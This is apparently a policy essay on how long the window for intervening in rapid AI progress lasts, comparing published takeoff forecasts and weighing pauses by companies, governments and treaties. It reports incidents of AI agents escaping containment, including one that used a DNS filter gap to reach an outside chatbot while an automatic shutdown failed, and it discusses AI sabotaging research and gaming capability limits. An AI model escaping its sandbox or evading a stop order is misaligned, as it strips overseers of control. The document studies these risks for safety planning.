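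Subtracting the opening date from the forecast closing date gives the window's length when the opening date is fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland fix SC in March 2027, so their thirteen months to ASI are a true median window. Subtraction also works when the window opens with a past event. Anthropic's progress began to speed up around October 2025, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If the window opened with that speedup, there is a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI arrives within about 27 months of its opening.

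### Most likely year or median

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the forecasters' most likely single year for the events it describes, but many readers took it for the median. The AI Futures Project added a note in November 2025 saying that its forecasters' medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that when the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder (SC) was 2030.

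The most likely year and the median year can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. In early 2026, Lifland's most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029, but his median was 2035. The date by which a government should be ready for AGI would therefore differ by about six or seven years depending on which measure it used.

The writers set the story's takeoff in the year they thought most likely, but they described its length as roughly their median guess. A reader who took every date as a median would expect takeoff too early but get its length about right.

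In the story, getting from SC to ASI takes nine months, while the median in the forecast Kokotajlo and Lifland published with it is thirteen. The story's SAR arrives a month later than their median date, its SIAR arrives in the same month, and its ASI arrives four months earlier. Lifland explained on AXRP that the forecast influenced how the team spaced the milestones, but that they made few changes because altering the speed of takeoff in a long, detailed story would have taken a lot of work.

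### Assumptions about computing power and slowdowns

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast holds training compute fixed, while OpenBrain's computing power in the story keeps growing at its normal rate. The difference matters most for slow takeoffs. If a company runs out of algorithmic improvements and its computing power is fixed, progress can stall for decades, which helps explain why the forecast's 80 percent range for ASI extends beyond 2100. With more chips, the company might start making progress again.

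When Lifland and Kokotajlo slowed the scenario to 65 percent of its original pace, takeoff ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, about half a year longer.

Forecasts also differ in whether they account for people deliberately slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues have consistently left such slowdowns out only since August 2026. Their earlier supporting documents implied that they adjusted for slowdowns, though some of the forecasters didn't. Their earlier forecasts may therefore answer a slightly different question from the later ones, even if the milestones have the same names.

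For someone planning an intervention, the forecast that assumes no slowdown is more useful. It gives the time available to start a slowdown, whereas a forecast that assumes one may already include the effect of the measure they are considering. Ideally, forecasters would publish both. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because a single probability doesn't help officials see what their decisions would do.

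### One company or the whole field

Every milestone in the story is about OpenBrain's internal systems. The AI Futures Project imagined other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027 the other American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind.

Suppose the window opens when these companies also have an SC, since it is then much harder for a government to contain the technology by controlling one company. If they stay six months behind, they get one in September 2027, one month after OpenBrain reaches SAR. If the window closes when one company has SAR, its length is then minus one month.

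The closing event has the same problem. DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes. If the committee shuts Agent-4 down and nobody stops DeepCent, a similar AI could appear in China in about two months, or somewhat longer because DeepCent has fewer chips. Shutting down Agent-4 would then gain only about that much time, unless the American government also negotiated with China or sabotaged its project.

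### Figures go out of date

Forecasters have been changing their dates so quickly that a figure's age matters as much as its source. Lifland's AXRP interview appeared on August 3, 2026, but its figures date from early 2026, since Lifland mentioned Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent release that the forecasts didn't yet take into account. Lifland's median for AC was 2032 in the interview, mid-2030 in April and January 2030 in August.

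A forecast's dates can change while the length of the window stays about the same. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for both AC and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the medians hardly changed. An older forecast is therefore safer to use for the window's length than for its opening date, as long as the forecaster's view of takeoff speed has stayed the same.

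### Published figures side by side

The table below sets the main published figures next to the events they run between. Davidson's figures are those for the world economy.

| Source and date of the estimate | Opening event | Closing event | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *AI 2027* story, April 2025 | SC | ASI | 9 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC | ASI | Median 13 months; 80 percent range from 3 months to over 70 years |
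| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | AC | ASI | Median about 2 years (Lifland) or 1 year (Kokotajlo) |
| Lifland on AXRP, early 2026 | AC | TED-AI | Median about 1.25 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 25 percent chance of under 1 year, 50 percent of under 3 |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses every person in most professions | Median answers: 10 percent chance within 2 years, 75 percent within 30 |

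The survey is the oldest source, and its summary figures combine very different groups. Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent it to about 550 people and got 170 responses. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on general AI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Respondents from the general AI conferences gave the highest median probability of a takeoff within thirty years, 90 percent, while the most cited authors gave 50 percent. The overall figure is 75 percent in large part because 72 of the 170 responses came from the general AI conferences. The groups' medians for a takeoff within two years were closer, between 5 and 15 percent.

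Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents were asked directly how likely superintelligence was to follow within a given time, so readers don't have to subtract one median date from another. Davidson's probabilities have the same advantage.

### Which figures can be converted

Figures that start at AC and SC are partly comparable because AC comes first, by roughly a year in the AI Futures Model. That year could account for most of the difference between Lifland's median of two years from AC and the 2025 forecast's median of thirteen months from SC. Opinion also changed somewhat, since the model's probability of a takeoff from SC as short as the 2025 median was only 38 percent.

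Forecasters can convert exactly between milestones in the same model, because every simulated future includes a date for each one. Lifland, for example, could look up the median time from TED-AI to ASI. A reader who knows only the median times from AC to TED-AI (1.25 years) and from AC to ASI (2 years) might subtract them and guess nine months, but the difference between two medians may not be the median time between the milestones.

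Davidson's figures are harder to convert. His takeoff begins earlier, when he guesses AI would still be doing less than half of AI research. It could end earlier or later, because his final AI has to match ordinary professionals at every task, while a TED-AI has to match the best experts at nearly every task. His median of three years covers a period that overlaps with Lifland's 1.25 years but doesn't clearly contain it. Converting one into the other would require adding Davidson's 20 percent milestone to the AI Futures Model and seeing when it occurs.

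The survey can't be converted into a precise figure, but its definitions suggest which way the difference should go. AI that can do most professions probably comes after AC, which only has to write code. If so, the survey's window opens later than Lifland's and should be shorter, assuming both close at about the same time. Lifland gave a 50 percent chance that AC would lead to ASI within two years, so the chance of reaching ASI within two years of the survey's starting point should be at least 50 percent. The survey's median answer was 10 percent, and adjusting for the different milestones makes this disagreement bigger.

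Two things weaken that conclusion. The order could be reversed if AI learns ordinary jobs before it can replace a leading company's programmers. The survey's endpoint could also come later than ASI, since many professions involve physical work and AI would need very good robots to surpass every nurse or builder. Müller and Bostrom didn't explain what "most professions" meant in their questions, and later wrote that they might have done better to do so. One expert replied that it was impossible to say what a "typical human" is.

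Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift AI forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. That is longer than most of the windows in the table.

### What a published window should state

Few published figures come with everything a reader needs. Lifland's two-year median from AC to ASI comes closer than most, because Lifland named both events and estimated the length of the window itself. Lifland also gave an 80th percentile of about ten years, which shows how long a slow takeoff might last. But someone hearing the interview in August would have to work out that the figure was months old, and wouldn't know whether it allowed for governments or companies slowing development.

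Anyone who publishes a window should state:

- the opening and closing events, with definitions that someone could check and the date of each definition, since forecasters have lowered the bar for SAR while keeping its name
- the median length of the window itself, a range, and the chance that it lasts longer than one year and longer than three
- whether each date is a median, a most likely year or a date from a single story
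- what the forecast assumes about growth in computing power and about deliberate slowdowns
- whether the events concern one company's internal systems, several companies' systems or products that the public can use
- the month in which the forecaster made the estimate, as well as the month of publication

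## Who would intervene, and how that decides the milestones

Much of the disagreement about when the window opens and closes comes from people imagining different actors taking different steps. A year is too short to negotiate most treaties, but a company could stop and restart its models many times in that period. Similarly, the date when the public finds out matters a great deal if Congress is the one intervening, but hardly at all if a company's managers are.

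| Who acts, and how | Earliest event that allows it | Last event after which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own model | Its staff or monitoring software notice a problem | Managers can no longer switch off their own data centers, or copies of the model run elsewhere |
| A government orders a pause | Officials decide that the risk justifies one | The government can no longer shut down its AI companies, or a rival country has an equally dangerous AI |
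| Several states agree on limits | Each government wants limits and can check on the others | Someone can build or run dangerous AI where inspectors won't find it |
| The public presses for any of these | People hear of an incident or disclosure and understand it | The company or government no longer has time to respond |

None of the opening events in the table is a level of AI ability.

### A company stopping its own model

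An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how quickly a company can act and what can go wrong. An AI agent was working on a training task in a supposedly offline environment when it found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and OpenAI took roughly two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

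OpenAI had announced a stricter rule the month before. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false must pause the run immediately. Under that rule, the run should have ended well over an hour earlier than it did.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards the company now uses, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026)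 says the stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job. People first have to notice the problem and make that decision, and in September it took up to 18 minutes just to raise and acknowledge the alert.

Stopping a model gets harder once staff start using it for their ordinary work. At that stage, an OpenAI model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so its actions directly affect the systems the company runs on. OpenAI requires a safety review before this stage. For any one model, that review is probably the last point when a company can be confident that stopping it will work.

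OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless the company could justify continuing it, so nobody would have to recognize a dangerous milestone first.

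### A government ordering a pause

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could slow its AI companies now, with almost no preparation. The simplest option is to make them spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models, which would leave none for building better ones. A milder version would require 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the companies publish. Publication removes the need to judge whether research is about safety, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would be sharing the results with its competitors.

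If the government can act now, a political decision opens the window for a pause. The AI Futures Project still uses the automated coder (AC) as its trigger, and is confident that slowing aggressively would be good from about that point. Some of its team think starting today would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

People also disagree about what would prompt the political decision. Jurkovic thinks a California law or executive order is possible within 6 to 12 months, but expects the federal government to be worth lobbying only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that governments will eventually try to slow AI, because of further incidents or because the speed of progress alarms people. Leicht worries that nobody has agreed on what slowing AI would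 involve, so policymakers may adopt a flawed version.

A government's power to order a pause ends when it can no longer shut down its AI companies. A pause could stop being useful earlier, because a rival country might develop the same dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project puts China 4 to 8 months behind the United States, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and a halt would cut off new ones.

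In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has more room than that. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a lead in computing power matters more for speed as AI does more of the research. But that advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed.

### Several states agreeing on limits

An agreement between states takes longer because each government has to want it and be able to check that the others are complying. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic says a global slowdown would similarly require the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. A report summarized by Fudan University concludes that a company pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would fall behind competitors that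 carried on.

The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline helps the two governments learn about a problem, but it doesn't let either verify what the other is building.

States could act much faster if they prepared in advance. The AI Futures Project expects Washington to find it harder to agree on auditors with Beijing than to appoint its own. If the two governments agreed on a pause before anyone had developed ways to verify it, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips. With monitoring equipment already in place, they could let data centers keep running existing models while checking that nobody was training new ones.

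The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, compared with about one year for an American pause. Which measure people favor therefore depends partly on how much time they think is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes stopping AI development altogether. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this. Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China.

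States have the longest lead time, and their window may close first. As Barnett's chip example showed, limits on training do much less once a dangerous model exists. Chips that inspectors don't know about would also weaken a treaty.

### The public pressing for action

The public can't stop a training run, so it has to persuade someone who can. That makes its deadline earlier than the government's. If a government needs three months to bring in a pause and will lose the power to enforce one in December, public pressure has to succeed by September.

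The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that pressure to intervene can build within weeks. Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

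This is only partial evidence about the public, because the petition's signers work in the industry and understood the incident better than most people. Altman also said the breach itself had forced OpenAI to pause training, so the petition may have had little to do with the pause.

### What a six-week delay changed

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft.

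Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modeling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly low.

The two figures are far apart because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms with the help of its existing models, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that research runs at twice the ordinary pace with today's models and would run at 2.1 times with the next one. If that model arrives 42 days late, the company loses 0.1 × 42, or about 4 days of ordinary progress, which it makes up in 2 days. But if the delayed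 model were the first dangerous one, the resulting delay could be much closer to six weeks.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would set it back very little. Another commenter thought staff would probably expose the company if it used a pause to hide that it was racing ahead.

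The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to finish security work before the next model exists. Whether it can finish in time depends on how long the work takes, and Christiano estimated that security good enough to prevent theft would take at least months.

Measures that slow the research itself have larger effects. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that a company can spend on making its AI more capable.

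| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and 4 weeks to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to SAR and 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI (Lifland) |
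| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

A waiting period causes more delay than a single late run because every new model has to wait. These delays add up, so later milestones move further. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, compared with Lifland's four weeks for TED-AI. They still consider 126 days a modest delay for a 60-day wait, since researchers can keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period wouldn't provide that much time.

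These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they share its assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up its own research. If research speeds up less than the model assumes, waiting periods will achieve less, because they work by interrupting that speedup.

### Acting changes the window

A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes gives the wrong length for people who do. An intervention that delays the closing event by d turns a window of length W into one of length W + d, so a fast measure can buy time for a slow one. If people start both measures when the window opens, the fast one taking ℓ and the slow one taking L, both can finish in time if

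ℓ < W and L < W + d

The 2025 forecast puts 13 months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, so a treaty that takes 20 months to negotiate would come seven months too late without any other action. If a government could cap computing power within two months, and the cap delayed superintelligence by a year, the window would last 25 months and the treaty would be ready five months before it closed. If the only other measure were a 14-day waiting period, the window would still be less than 15 months long, too short for the treaty.

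Larsen and Dean recommend this sequence. They think a year's delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable.

The timing and type of an intervention determine which part of the period it lengthens. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing AI before AC would delay AC considerably but lengthen takeoff less. Looking only at the window from AC to superintelligence would therefore understate the benefit of an early slowdown, because it leaves out the extra time to prepare before AC. A fixed cap on computing power also adds most of its time while AI is relatively weak, although the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later, when stronger AI could help with alignment and haste is riskier.

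In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that caps on AI R&D compute slow progress immediately, while rules that make researchers use older models have more of their effect in the long run. Political feasibility aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two.

Interventions can also shorten the window. During a long international pause, countries might accumulate chips that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use all of those chips at once, and the resulting takeoff might be very fast. A window calculated without interventions is therefore a starting point for planning, and the actual window may be longer or shorter.

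### Can people still correct AI after it automates research?

Even when people specify who would intervene and how, they disagree about several facts. The most important is whether a company could still withdraw or replace its AI once the AI was doing all the research. The answer largely determines whether to place the end of the window at SAR or later.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation twice, in July and September, and the automatic shutdown failed the second time. These models were still far from automating AI research, so a SAR would probably be better at evading controls. But in September people stopped the run, paused the company's most capable models and discarded the one responsible. The company still had human researchers who could do its work during the pause, and a fully automated company might not.

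Companies could test this by withdrawing their newest model from research for a few weeks, without warning, and seeing whether the work continues safely with an older one. A company that couldn't manage this in 2027 would be very unlikely to manage it after SAR. OpenAI already has groups of its strongest models try to break out of containment. A harder test would give the models the same access as staff and check whether a stop order reached every copy. If companies kept passing both tests as the models improved, there would be a good case that the window closes at a later event. The AI Futures Project suggests that researchers use only models trained at least nine months earlier. This would also help, because it delays the point at which AI could sabotage the research or shape its successor's goals.

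### Does action need public knowledge?

Companies evidently don't need public awareness to intervene. Anthropic had already started its delay when Lotz (2026) reported it on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and no alarming incident had occurred. OpenAI stopped its run in September before outsiders had heard about it.

But these decisions by single companies had limited effects. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and Anthropic's delay barely moves the dates in Lifland's model. Adding a year or more would require rules that bind competitors, so at least some governments have to know enough to impose them. Officials could get that information from confidential reports, though existing disclosure laws don't require companies to report that they have automated their research.

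The next year may show how much public alarm governments need before they act. If a legislature imposed a waiting period or a cap on computing power in 2027 without a new incident, that would suggest that general worry about AI is enough to make governments act, and that their window is already open. If governments acted only after a disaster, there would be a much stronger case for dating the window's opening to public awareness.

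### Must the milestones come in the modeled order?

In most forecasts of takeoff, AI automates coding first, then research, then everything else, and loss of control comes near the end. But in the Hugging Face attack, AI agents escaped their developer's controls and broke into another company before AC had arrived, by the forecasters' own estimates. The escape was temporary and limited, so it wasn't the loss of control that forecasters worry about most, but it does show that AI can start to slip out of people's control before it can do all the coding.

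The order could also fail in the other direction. In ronbodkin's model, slow improvement in one research skill delays TED-AI until February 2029. People would then have a long period in which AI did much of the research but still needed human judgment.

A government that waits for one milestone risks both errors. It could reduce that risk by acting on whichever of several events comes first, such as a company reaching AC or an AI evading a stop order. A company that responds to alerts doesn't need the milestones to come in any particular order.

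Someone could settle much of this question by keeping a public, dated list of incidents and research milestones. If escapes kept getting more serious while research automation stalled, the forecasters' milestones would be a poor guide to when people lose control.

### Can people see the closing event in time?

The AI Futures Project says in a footnote to its proposals that some signs of an AI takeover are unmistakable, such as more than a billion deaths, but that governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. Earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's data center, are more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

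Measures of AI ability have problems too. Lifland and colleagues say they don't know what length of coding task would correspond to AC, or whether any finite length would. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game the limit. A model that never used the letter "Z", for example, would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable. They think the proposal would be good but that other ways of slowing AI would be better.

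People might be slow to agree that a milestone has been reached, even a clear one. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone accepts that AC has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, which is one of its reasons for considering an earlier start.

Limits on what companies do are easier to check than limits on what AI can do. An auditor inside a company could check whether it was spending more than 15 percent of its computing power on capabilities research without deciding how close its models were to SAR. But such a limit measures risk only indirectly, because a company could stay within it and still build something dangerous, though more slowly.

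Governments could test whether people could see the closing event in time by sending two or three independent teams into the same company. Each team would judge separately whether the company had reached AC and whether its managers could still shut down every copy of its models. If the teams' dates for AC differed by more than a few months, AC would be a poor trigger for a window that might last only a year. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself wrote.
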